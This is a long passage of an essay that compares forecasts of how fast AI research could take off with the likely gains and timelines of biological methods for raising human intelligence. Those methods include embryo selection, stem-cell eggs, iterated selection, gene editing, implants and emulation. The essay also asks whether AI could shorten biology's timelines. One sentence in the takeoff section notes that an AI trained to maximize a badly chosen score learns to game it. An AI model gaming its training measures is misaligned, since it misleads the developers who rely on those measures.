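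These dates come from several methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up reported by AI company staff gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only the runs of the December model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration. It becomes later if the runs must also match a smaller acceleration in May.

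The methods are less independent than they look, because most extend a few months of data from one company. Anthropic may keep up the pace of its unusually fast year, but extending that pace in a straight line doesn't show that it will. If a model assigned less than a 4% probability to what then happened, keeping only the few runs that match may not correct the model's error. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and had no firm explanation of the error. The update is good evidence that the takeoff will start earlier, but weaker evidence about how long it will last.

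Christiano has shortened his forecast too. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that apart from its timing, the future Christiano describes is close to the one he might have outlined in 2016. So Christiano still expects continuous progress rather than Yudkowsky's sudden jump, but he now thinks the steep part of the curve may be very near.

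In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of these changes but suspects that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Why Patel changed his mind

In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel gave as his main reason that AI couldn't keep learning on the job as people do. Early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He thinks it will match the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 at the latest and perhaps in 2027.

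METR's findings persuaded him in part, but his main argument is a comparison with mathematics. AI has solved many famous mathematical problems by searching at length and combining known ideas from different areas. It has shown little ability to invent new concepts, which is what mathematicians value most. AI companies, by contrast, want whatever makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if no one can explain why it works.

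His example is the transformer. Several researchers had seen the value of attention, its core mechanism, before the transformer was published in 2017. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have combined the pieces two years earlier. A system that continually tried such combinations might have done so.

Critics replied that the hard part is deciding what to measure, since a system trained to maximize a badly chosen score will learn to game it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He also argues that improvements found on one task tend to help with others, as happened with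 the transformer, which researchers built for translation, so AI that is good only at AI research could still produce AI that is good at everything. He expects the research AI to make about six years' worth of progress in one year, as much as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

That amount falls between the two that Forethought considered, so Patel's forecast is bold but not extreme. But some of his measures would be slow to use. The relativity test, for example, would require training a new model from scratch for every attempt. The models in Epoch AI's experiment with SDPO did badly even with a clear score to improve, which also counts against the "months" end of his range, though much less against a couple of years.

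### The case for gradual change

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence for a software explosion is too weak to make it the default expectation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives it a 10 to 20% chance of happening within three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

His alternative has much in common with Hanson's. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI with the Industrial Revolution. More horsepower was only one part of that change. Farming, transport, law and finance also changed, and people moved to cities. If AI is similar, many things besides AI's capabilities will have to change before growth and technology accelerate, and those changes will take time.

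Nathan Lambert has a different reason for doubting that the end point is close. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he agrees that models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large groups of chips. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to make the resulting models dramatically different in kind. He suggests that researchers who see their engineering speed up may be assuming too much about everything else.

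Companies may adopt AI more slowly than its capabilities improve. Computers and the internet took decades to have a noticeable effect on economic growth. In 2023 Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years, but he expected companies to take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%. He expected businesses to take time to adopt it, workers to resist it, and people to be cautious about letting it make decisions. There are already signs of this gap. One question in Patel's interview with Christiano was why growth in AI revenue was slowing if progress had doubled.

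Slow adoption is a good reason not to expect the whole economy to change within a year or two. It is a weaker argument against a software explosion, which doesn't need many customers. An AI company may even prefer to use a new model for its own research rather than sell it. Davidson therefore expected AI to spread through AI research about as fast as its abilities allowed. Slow adoption would hold back the explosion only if progress depended on something outside the data centre, such as new chip factories.

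Both views can be right for a while, as in Cotra's description of a fast takeoff. In that case, someone who judged AI's progress by its effect on the economy would get very little warning.

### Comparing the forecasts

Mowshowitz lists several end points that people mix up when they discuss timelines, including AI with a particular ability, an effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. The starting points also vary. The AI Futures Project starts when AI automates coding, so its takeoff includes the time AI needs to become good at choosing research. Forethought starts after AI has developed that skill, and estimates how much progress would happen in a fixed period of one year. Christiano and Erdil start from today, so their forecasts include the time before the takeoff as well as the takeoff itself.

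Comparing the numbers directly would therefore be misleading. Most of Erdil's 14 years, for example, is a wait for full automation, and he could expect a fairly quick takeoff after that.

| Forecaster | Starting point | End point | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | 50% chance of under 3 years |
| Davidson, 2023 | AGI | Superintelligence | Probably under 1 year |
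| Davidson, 2023 | Companies use AI for 20% of economic tasks | They use it for more than 95% | About 10 years |
| Forethought, 2025 | Full automation of AI research | One year later | 60% chance of more than 3 years of progress, 20% of more than 10 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence | Under 1 year, in a deliberately fast scenario |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 |
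| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance of under 14 months |
| Christiano, November 2026 | November 2026 | Superintelligence | One in three chance of under 1 year |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best AI researchers | AI matches the best experts in every field | About 1 year |
| Erdil, November 2026 | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of about 14 years |

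## What can biology do to raise human intelligence, and how long would it take?

Researchers first have to develop a germline method, and then the children have to grow up. Growing up alone takes longer than the 14 years that Erdil expects before AI research is fully automated. Methods for adults avoid that wait, but no existing one makes a healthy adult substantially more intelligent.

Germline methods rely on thousands of genetic variants that each affect intelligence slightly. Researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people to estimate how strongly each variant is associated with higher or lower results. Adding up these small effects gives a polygenic score, which can predict a trait from a person's DNA even if nobody knows what the variants do in the brain.

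### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can take a few cells from each one, read the DNA and compute a polygenic score. The parents can then start a pregnancy with the highest-scoring embryo. This selection doesn't change any DNA, so the parents could have had the same child without it.

The expected gain, compared with picking an embryo at random, is

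gain = selection intensity × spread of predicted IQ among siblings.

Selection intensity is how many standard deviations (SDs) the best of a group lies above the group's average. It averages 1.16 for the best of five, 1.54 for the best of ten and 2.51 for the best of a hundred. The spread is the SD of the predicted IQs of embryos with the same parents.

Suppose that a score explains 10% of the variance in IQ. Across the whole population, its predictions have an SD of √0.10 × 15, or 4.74 points. About half of the genetic variance lies between families, and embryos from the same parents don't differ in that half, so the spread among siblings is 4.74 ÷ √2, or 3.35 points. The best of ten embryos would therefore gain

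1.54 × 3.35 = about 5 points.

This is an average, and the score leaves most of the differences between siblings unexplained. In roughly a third of families, a randomly chosen sibling would have been more intelligent than the selected child.

The original analysis, *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014), used a much larger spread. It considered what selection could do once prediction became good. According to a 2016 blog post, *Choose the best of your virtual children*, the paper assumed a spread of 7.5 points among siblings, which gives a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten. A score would have to explain half of all the variance in IQ to produce that spread, and no existing score comes close. Even so, Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

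Estimates based on real scores came out lower. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* describes a study in which Shai Carmi and colleagues simulated embryos from real and invented couples. Choosing the best of ten embryos raised IQ by about three points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, also found a gain of about three points with the best score available in 2016, and estimated that a perfect score based on common variants would add at most nine.

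### How accurate are the scores now?

A polygenic score can predict IQ across a population for reasons that don't help with choosing an embryo. If families with certain variants also tend to have more money or better schools, the score will partly measure those advantages. Siblings grow up in the same family, so comparing them removes most of this effect.

In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev uses a large sibling study's estimate that common genetic variants explain 14% of the variance in cognitive test results within families. Gusev calculates that even a perfect polygenic score based on common variants would then gain only about 6 IQ points when used to pick the best of ten embryos. The scores published at the time explained 4.9% of the variance, which gives 3.6 points by the same formula.

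Herasight, a company that tests embryos, has since built a stronger score. It explains 16.4% of the variance in results on a short reasoning test taken by volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health database. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings, each SD of the score went with a difference of 0.355 SDs in the test result, compared with 0.406 in the general population. Using the sibling figure, the spread among a couple's embryos is 0.355 × 15 ÷ √2, or 3.8 points, and the best of ten gains 5.8 points, only slightly more than the 5 points in the worked example.

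The true gain in intelligence may be larger, because the test has only 13 questions and the same person's results vary considerably between sittings. This noise makes the relationship between DNA and ability look weaker than it is. Correcting for it, and combining the British data with 736 pairs of American siblings, raises 0.355 to about 0.45 and the gain from ten embryos to about 7 points. Gusev's 14% also comes from imperfect tests, and a similar correction would raise his limit from 6 points to nearly 8. So the company and Gusev disagree more about whether the gain is worth much than about its size.

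Outsiders can't fully check Herasight's score because the company keeps its method secret. The journal published the results without the method's details, although one of the three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless it included them. But the company repeated its main tests with a weaker score based on public data, and the results supported the same conclusions about siblings.

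The score also works less well for people of non-European ancestry, since most of the data comes from Europeans. In an American sample, it kept 66% of its strength among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans, though the second figure comes from only 136 people. At those rates, 7 points would shrink to about 5 and 4 points, respectively. The score may work less well for children born today, too. *Want a tall, smart child?*, an article by researchers who evaluated these tests, points out that the scores are based on people now in their 50s and 60s, who grew up in very different surroundings.

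Most patients don't have ten embryos to choose from either. Branwen puts the typical number at about five, and the best of those may not survive freezing or lead to a birth. Selecting from ten embryos with the 2016 score could gain three points, but when he modelled these losses for two groups of IVF patients, the gain fell to 0.4 points in one group and 0.7 in the other. If the same proportion were lost today, Herasight's 7 points would shrink to between 1 and 2.

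A small average gain has a larger effect at the top of the range. If a group of children gained the full 7 points, more than four times as many of them would have an IQ above 145. But if only 1% of births used the method, the number of people above 145 in each generation would rise by just 3 or 4%.

Embryo selection needs no further development. Branwen dates the first birth after polygenic screening to 2020, and American companies now sell predictions of intelligence as well as disease risk. Many other countries allow embryo tests only for serious diseases.

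### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

Even with better scores, selection is limited by the number of embryos, which depends mainly on how many eggs doctors can safely collect. Stem cells could provide many more eggs. A laboratory would turn blood or skin cells into stem cells that can become any type of cell, then grow these into eggs. With Herasight's corrected accuracy, choosing the best of 100 embryos would add about 12 IQ points, and choosing the best of 1,000 would add about 15.

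Choosing among more embryos soon adds little, because each further gain requires a rarer combination of variants. A gain of 30 IQ points, or 2 SD, would require choosing among billions of embryos. Making eggs from stem cells is therefore more useful as a step towards the stronger methods below than for a single round of selection.

In 2016 the biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi made eggs from the skin cells of mice, and the eggs produced healthy pups that had healthy pups of their own. *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) describes how Conception, a startup that works with Hayashi, turned human blood cells into stem cells and grew these into miniature ovaries containing immature eggs. The eggs still have to grow to full maturity.

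Sperm is at a similar stage. The European Animal Research Association's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* reports that researchers at the University of Pennsylvania combined reprogrammed human cells with supporting cells from mouse testes and transplanted them into mice. Some of the human cells began the cell division that leads to sperm, but none finished developing. Others have claimed to make human sperm outside the body. *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) considers these claims and the remaining scientific and safety problems.

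An egg that looks mature may still be unsafe. It needs the right number of chromosomes and DNA free of the damage that can occur while cells multiply in a dish. It also needs the right epigenetic marks, which are chemical tags that switch genes on and off. Eggs and sperm carry different marks, and an embryo with the wrong ones may die or develop serious disorders. Cloned animals often have such problems. tsvibt considers correcting these marks the main bottleneck for germline methods, and nobody has fully worked out how to do it. A cautious developer would also want to see the method produce healthy monkeys before using it in people, and macaques take about four years to grow up.

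Forecasts for this technology have slipped before. When Branwen wrote in 2016 and 2017, researchers talked about using it to help infertile couples in five or ten years. That time has passed without anyone making a usable human egg from stem cells. *Iterated embryo selection*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites forecasts from the site Metaculus for the first birth from stem-cell eggs or sperm. The median date is 2033 in one version of the page and 2036 in another. Conception's result makes these dates plausible, but clinics would need more time after a first birth before they could offer the method widely.

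### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Animal breeders get large changes by selecting in every generation. In humans this would take centuries, but laboratories could do it without waiting for each generation to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom called this iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and choose again. They supposed that each round would take six months or less. Only embryos from the last round would become children.

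If each round chose the best of ten and gained 7 points, five rounds would gain about 36 points in two and a half years. The real gain would be smaller, because each round uses up some of the variation that later rounds need. The laboratory would also have to start with many donors or use part of the selection to avoid inbreeding. In either case the child would be less closely related to the couple raising it, which could put many people off.

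Two variations might avoid making embryos in every round. The first, which tsvibt calls iterated meiotic selection, would repeat only the cell division that shuffles parental DNA, and pick the best cells each time. Nobody can yet make human cells do this repeatedly in a dish. If that became possible, he thinks the process might take a few months and cost very roughly $100,000.

The second is chromosome selection. Each parent has two copies of every chromosome and normally passes on a random mixture of them. Choosing the better copy of all 23 from each parent would raise the child's score by about 3.8 SD, if the chromosomes mattered equally. At Herasight's corrected accuracy, that is about 26 IQ points in a single step. Branwen similarly estimated a gain of about 2 SD from choosing chromosomes, or eggs and sperm, before fertilisation. The obstacle he named is that reading the DNA of an egg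 or sperm normally destroys it.

The claim of gains well above 2 SDs comes from a calculation by tsvibt. It starts with a score that explains at least 12% of the variance in IQ, so the score's correlation with IQ is about a third. If repeated selection raised the score by 10 SDs, predicted IQ would rise by a third as much, or 3.3 SDs (50 points). The result depends heavily on the accuracy of the score. The same selection would give 33 points with the score Gusev considered, which explains 4.9% of the variance, and 67 points with Herasight's corrected figure.

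The technique requires making mature eggs and sperm, or something equivalent, reliably and repeatedly. Branwen thought it was more than ten years away, and possibly several decades. Supporters in 2026 talk of a couple of decades for strong germline methods. As with the eggs themselves, there is no steady trend to extrapolate from, so these figures are little more than informed guesses.

### Editing embryos

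Gene editing would change variants directly instead of relying on chance to combine them. A molecular tool finds a chosen place in the DNA and rewrites it. In principle, the gain depends only on how many changes the tool can make safely.

Raising IQ substantially through gene editing would take many edits. If 10,000 equally common and equally important variants together explained 35% of the variance in IQ, changing one copy of one variant would add about an eighth of an IQ point, and a gain of 30 points would take 240 correct edits. Some variants matter more than others, so editing the strongest first would reduce the number needed.

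The first difficulty is knowing which variants to edit. People inherit neighbouring pieces of DNA together, so a variant can predict intelligence merely because it sits next to one that affects it. That doesn't matter for selection, because the embryo inherits both variants, but editing only the neighbour won't change intelligence.

The second is safety. Editing tools sometimes cut or change DNA in the wrong place. If each edit had a 1% chance of causing serious harm, 240 edits would seriously harm about 91% of embryos. Even a 0.1% chance per edit would mean serious harm to about 21%. A laboratory could reduce the danger by editing stem cells, checking their DNA and keeping only the good ones. But it would then have to turn a stem cell into a healthy embryo, which brings back the problem of epigenetic marks.

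Another approach would be to edit the stem cells in a man's testes, which would then make the sperm naturally. To produce most of the sperm, the edited cells would have to outgrow their unedited neighbours. A participant in the discussion of *Methods for strong human germline engineering* objects that asking how to make cells do that is rather like asking how to make a cancer.

Current gene-editing techniques suit one or a few changes, such as correcting a single disease gene. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". He has a commercial interest in embryo selection, the alternative to editing, but the technical problems support his estimate.

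The law is another obstacle. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. Most countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and professional societies have called for a ten-year moratorium. These rules mostly target editing, so repeated selection or chromosome selection might fall outside some of them, though governments could extend the rules once either method became practical.

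### Would such large gains add up?

Every prediction of a gain above 2 SD assumes that small genetic effects keep adding up. The evidence for this comes from people within about 2 SD of the average, among whom IQ rises with the polygenic score in nearly a straight line. Rare variants with large effects matter more at the extremes, and polygenic scores mostly leave them out.

Nobody has a score 10 SDs above the average. Fewer than one person in 10²³ would have one by chance, and 10²³ is many billions of times the number of people who have ever lived. Variants that each help on their own might do the same job in the brain. If so, having all of them would add less than the sum of their separate effects. In tsvibt's example, if each further SD of the score added 10% less than the one before, the gain would fall from 50 points to 33. If each added 20% less, it would fall to 22. Moderate overlap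 would still leave a large gain, but there are no data on whether the overlap would be moderate.

Breeders have moved traits such as the growth of chickens far beyond anything in the original flocks, so small genetic effects can keep adding up. But modern meat chickens are prone to leg and heart problems, which suggests that strong selection for one trait may harm health.

Herasight's researchers looked for similar side effects in a sample of American children. Those with higher scores had fewer symptoms of psychosis, attention problems and sleep problems, and no more signs of autism. This makes harm from ordinary embryo selection less likely, but it can't rule out harm from raising a score several times further than occurs naturally.

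Parents' genes can affect a child through the home the parents create, even when the child doesn't inherit them. In UK Biobank, Gusev notes, variants associated with higher intelligence in the people who carried them tended to be associated with lower intelligence in their children who had not inherited them. The correlation was −0.59, and nobody has fully explained it. Unrepresentative volunteers could account for part of it, but simulations of that bias produced only −0.26. Gusev doubts that the genes have opposite effects in parents and children, and suspects some unknown distortion in the scores. Comparing siblings removes much of the distortion for one round of selection, but any remaining error could grow over ten rounds with the same score.

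According to Algernon's law, if a simple change made people more intelligent without drawbacks, evolution should already have made it. This argument applies to all forms of enhancement. tsvibt accepts it but lists reasons enhancement could still work. Natural selection is weak compared with deliberate selection, so it leaves many slightly harmful genetic variants in place. Some drawbacks also no longer matter. For example, a brain that needs more food is a disadvantage in a famine but hardly in a modern city.

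A sensible programme would therefore go in stages, beginning with gains inside the known range. This would take longer, however, because a problem with adult intelligence or mental health might not appear until the first children had grown up.

### Editing the brains of adults

Enhanced adults could start work as soon as a treatment took effect, with no wait for children to grow up. The most direct idea is to make the same genetic changes in a living adult brain. tsvibt puts the optimistic ceiling for this at 2 or 3 SD, well below what he expects from germline methods. Many of the relevant genes act while the brain is developing, and editing them in an adult can't repeat that development.

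The main obstacle to editing genes in an adult brain is getting the editing tool into the cells. A laboratory editing an embryo has to change only one cell, and every later cell inherits the change. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons, which hardly ever divide, so the tool has to reach each one separately. The walls of the brain's blood vessels keep out most large molecules. Tiny fat particles, which carry some gene therapies through the blood, mostly end up in the liver. An injection into the brain reaches only the tissue near the needle.

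Some viruses get into neurons, and researchers use emptied versions of them to carry genes. But the most common type holds only about 4,700 letters of DNA, too few for many editing tools, let alone the instructions for hundreds of edits. The first dose also primes the immune system to attack the virus, which makes further doses difficult.

Partial delivery reduces the benefit quickly. If the tool reached half of the neurons and each edit worked in 60% of those, the average neuron would get only 30% of the intended changes. Editing neurons in the brain also has to be safer than editing cells in a dish, because researchers can't discard a badly edited brain cell and use a better one.

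The best-known proposal for this method has lost the confidence of one of its authors, who wrote in 2026 that it had been far too optimistic and could not work without major breakthroughs in both editing and delivery. He doubted that a small project could achieve them, though he still wanted a very large one to try. He thought germline methods were much easier and quite likely to work within a couple of decades. His doubts about the proposal are stronger evidence than the same opinion from an opponent, because he still supports enhancement and is planning further work on adults.

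### Implants, transplants and drugs

Brain-computer interfaces use electrodes to read signals from neurons or send signals to them. They already let some paralysed people control a computer. That restores a lost ability rather than improving reasoning, and tsvibt doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would help much with hard conceptual problems. Programmers would have to write software that does something useful with the signals of thought, and nobody knows how to do that.

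He prefers the idea of connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, which might learn to use the link by itself. About half of the human brain is wiring between regions, and electronic links could add more. Electrodes could also join one person's brain to another's, or to neurons growing in a dish.

tsvibt estimates that a major effect inside one brain would take more than a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000. If the number doubled every three years, closing that gap would take about 20 years, and clinical trials would come on top. Electrodes also tend to kill more neurons than they record from, which becomes intolerable with millions of them. Linking two people might need a hundred times fewer connections, so researchers could try it sooner, but two linked people may not think much better than two people talking. One former enhancement researcher who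 replied to him thought implants had more potential than this, partly because trials so far have deliberately avoided the brain areas most relevant to intelligence.

Surgeons could instead add new neurons. This would take more than 100 million, and researchers can't yet grow that many high-quality neurons. The new cells would also have to connect correctly with an adult brain. The same researcher warned that connections sometimes form wrongly even when the brain regrows its own after an injury, and that wrongly connected neurons do more harm than missing ones.

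Drugs are the easiest treatment to deliver but have achieved the least. Stimulants such as modafinil help tired people stay alert and can improve concentration, but their effects on rested, healthy people are small. tsvibt dismisses existing drugs as far too weak. He mentions the more ambitious idea of finding the signals that control whole stages of brain development and using them to give adults back a child's ability to learn, but he hasn't studied it enough to say whether it makes sense. The adult brain may also have removed many of the connections that such a treatment would need. Nobody has a candidate drug for this, and a new drug usually takes ten years or more to get from the laboratory to approval.

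### Whole brain emulation

A whole brain emulation would be a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain. If it worked, researchers could run it faster than the original brain, copy it and test changes to it, so the possible gain is very large. It is the least biological of these methods, and its timing is the hardest to predict.

To emulate a brain, researchers would need to scan every connection in it and know how each part behaves. In 2024, researchers completed a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but a human brain has about 600,000 times as many. A wiring map also doesn't show how the cells change over time. tsvibt argues that scientists understand fairly well what happens in a neuron within a second, but know little about processes longer than about five seconds, which include much of learning and thought.

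A prediction market once put the chance of an emulated human brain by 2039 at 48%. This is weak evidence, because traders have little reason to tie up money for so long to correct a bad price. An emulation that lacks some details of the brain might think in ways the person it was copied from would not, and partial success could help people build other kinds of AI.

### From birth to research

If parents chose an embryo in January 2027, the child would be born that autumn, leave school in about 2045, finish a first degree in about 2049 and complete a doctorate in the early 2050s. A very able child could go faster. John von Neumann completed his doctorate at 22, and some mathematicians do original work in their teens. People therefore usually assume that it takes 20 to 25 years from birth to become a working researcher, plus almost a year for pregnancy.

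Improving the method doesn't shorten this wait. Better genes might help a student learn calculus at eight, but the brain keeps developing into the twenties, and some kinds of judgement come only from experience. Starting later with a stronger method can also produce less by a given date than starting early with a weak one. If repeated selection took 20 years to develop, its first children would be toddlers in 2049, when children selected in 2027 would be 22.

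The first births would probably also be few. Regulators and parents might want to see healthy five-year-olds before thousands more parents used a new method, which would delay the first large group of births by five years or more. Public opinion could add to the delay. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Approval of IVF was similarly low until the first IVF baby was born in 1978, then rose sharply, and approval of embryo selection might too.

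The table's timelines start in late 2026 and assume that biology keeps advancing at about its present pace, which AI might change. The development times for repeated selection, editing and implants are rough judgements. tsvibt says all the numbers in his comparison are made up.

| Method | Likely gain | State in late 2026 | Years of development | Years from birth to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
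| Selecting among 5 to 10 embryos | 5 to 7 points in theory, perhaps 1 to 2 after IVF losses | On sale | 0 | 20–25 |
| Selecting among 100 to 1,000 embryos from stem-cell eggs | 12 to 15 points | Immature human eggs | 7–10 to the first birth | 20–25 |
| Repeated selection or chromosome selection | 2 SD or more, if small effects keep adding up | Not yet possible in humans | 10–20 or more | 20–25 |
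| Embryo editing | About 12 points per 100 correct edits | Only a few edits at a time, and illegal in most countries | 10 or more | 20–25 |
| Gene editing in adult brains | 2 to 3 SD at the very most | No way to reach enough neurons | Unknown, probably decades | None |
| Brain implants | Unknown | Fewer than 10,000 connections | 20 or more | None |
| Transplanted neurons | Unknown | Small experiments on brain damage | Unknown | None |
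| Drugs | Small | On sale, with no strong candidate in development | 0 for existing drugs, 10 or more for new ones | None |
| Whole brain emulation | Unknown, possibly very large | Complete wiring map of a fruit fly's brain | Unknown, probably decades | None |

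## Could AI shorten the wait for biology?

If AI made biologists much faster, strong enhancement methods might arrive before superintelligence. People might also be more willing to do without superintelligence if weaker AI were already producing cures. The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose might exempt AI built for biotechnology.

### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known forecast of what AI could do for biology comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who used to work in biology and neuroscience. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, counting from when "powerful AI" first exists. He defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed, runs in millions of copies and can direct a laboratory through a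 computer.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks the main limit is a lack of talented researchers, because the same few people often make several of these discoveries and many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes. He also thinks most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so millions of AI researchers could pursue many at once and make them at least ten times as often.

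The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Researchers worked out what CRISPR was for by comparing it with the DNA of viruses, and in the 1980s they had sequenced very few viruses. An idea that seems overdue in hindsight may have required data that did not exist yet.

Amodei accepts that intelligence can't remove every obstacle. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, some data don't exist until someone collects them, and living things are so complicated that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one part. Human laws and habits also slow progress, and the laws of physics can't be changed. Since many experiments have to follow one another, he is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. These views are compatible if the delay is roughly fixed, because a huge number of projects could go through the necessary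 rounds of experiments at the same time.

Amodei expects human trials to get faster too. Many are slow because the drug barely works, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. He assumes a drug that works very well would take about a year from start to finish, with a few attempts before one succeeds.

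A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei gives no reason for AI to stop near the level of the best humans. Amodei says in a footnote that AI will probably help build more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because experiments and other outside limits will slow even a very intelligent system. If he is wrong and a much smarter AI could replace most experiments with simulations, biology would go faster still, but that AI would be the superintelligence that advocates of human enhancement want to delay.

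### Why the slow stages set the total

Making ten times as many discoveries is different from finishing any one project ten times sooner. If a hundred laboratories each spend six years on a different disease, the world gets a hundred results but still waits six years for the first. Amodei's forecast is mostly about the number of results. But germline enhancement is a single project whose steps must happen in order. Researchers have to make safe eggs before they can raise healthy monkeys, and raise the monkeys before they can responsibly try the method in people.

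Suppose a project takes T years, and AI makes a fraction f of it s times as fast. The new length is

T × (1 − f + f/s).

If AI makes 40% of a ten-year project ten times faster, those four years shrink to 0.4 and the other six stay the same, so the project takes 6.4 years. Making the same 40% a hundred times faster saves only about four more months.

The table applies this to a method that makes eggs from stem cells and selects repeatedly among the embryos. The figures are invented, but the years before the first pregnancies add up to 15.5, within the 10 to 20 years or more that such a method might need. The middle column shows the times if AI makes only design and data analysis ten times as fast. The last column shows them if AI also makes laboratory work three times as fast and approval twice as fast.

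| Stage | Years without AI | With AI for design only | With AI for design, laboratory work and approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and data analysis | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Laboratory work | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Raising monkeys to adulthood | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Approval | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| First children, from pregnancy to age five | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **21.5** | **18.8** | **13.8** |

Even if AI finished everything else instantly, the monkeys and the first children would still take 10.5 years. A developer could save some of that time by starting pregnancies while the monkeys were still young. AI could make that choice safer only by predicting problems that would show up later in the monkeys.

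### What AI does at each stage now

AI has made the most progress in design. In November 2026, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that OpenAI's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Proteins matter for enhancement because gene-editing tools are proteins, and so are the shells of the viruses that carry genes into cells.

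*OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) describes the main experiment, in which GPT-6.2 was asked for very small proteins that would each attach to one of five human target proteins. GPT-6.2 chose the shapes. Specialised models then worked out amino acid sequences that would fold into those shapes, and picked the candidates worth making. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) showed signs of binding. Every target had at least one success, but 18 were for a single target and only one was for the hardest.

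An 11% success rate is useful because a laboratory can make hundreds of small proteins at once and keep the few that work. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), points out that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a higher rate, 19%, although the two experiments used partly different targets. GPT-6.2 did better at writing new sequences for existing proteins. Of 182 redesigned versions of one group of antibody fragments, 128 still bound their target. But a drug must do more than bind to its target, and Faisal notes that OpenAI published no data on how tightly the proteins bind, how well they work or whether they are toxic.

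Laboratory work is harder to speed up. AI has made slower gains in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology requires real experiments, according to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025). Robots can do some of this work. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that makes proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments, robots ran them, and the results were fed back to GPT-5 for the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the protein had fallen by 40%.

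This kind of automation makes each round of experiments much larger, and a good model may need fewer rounds, but neither makes a round shorter than the biology allows. Mixing proteins in a dish takes hours, but a human egg needs several months to mature in the body. If a recipe for growing eggs took four months to test, ten successive rounds would take more than three years, however many recipes the robots tried in each. AI would help most by finding an early sign of a good egg, so researchers could abandon bad recipes after a week.

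AI may also improve the proteins that turn ordinary cells back into stem cells, which is the first step in making eggs from skin or blood. OpenAI trained a small specialised model, GPT-4b micro, and used it with the company Retro Biosciences to redesign these proteins. In *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, OpenAI cautions that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value, because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

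Amodei hopes that AI will develop cell models or simulations accurate enough to replace some animal tests. These would be most useful for safety questions, such as whether an edited cell becomes cancerous. Like mice, they would be much less useful for showing that a treatment improves abstract reasoning.

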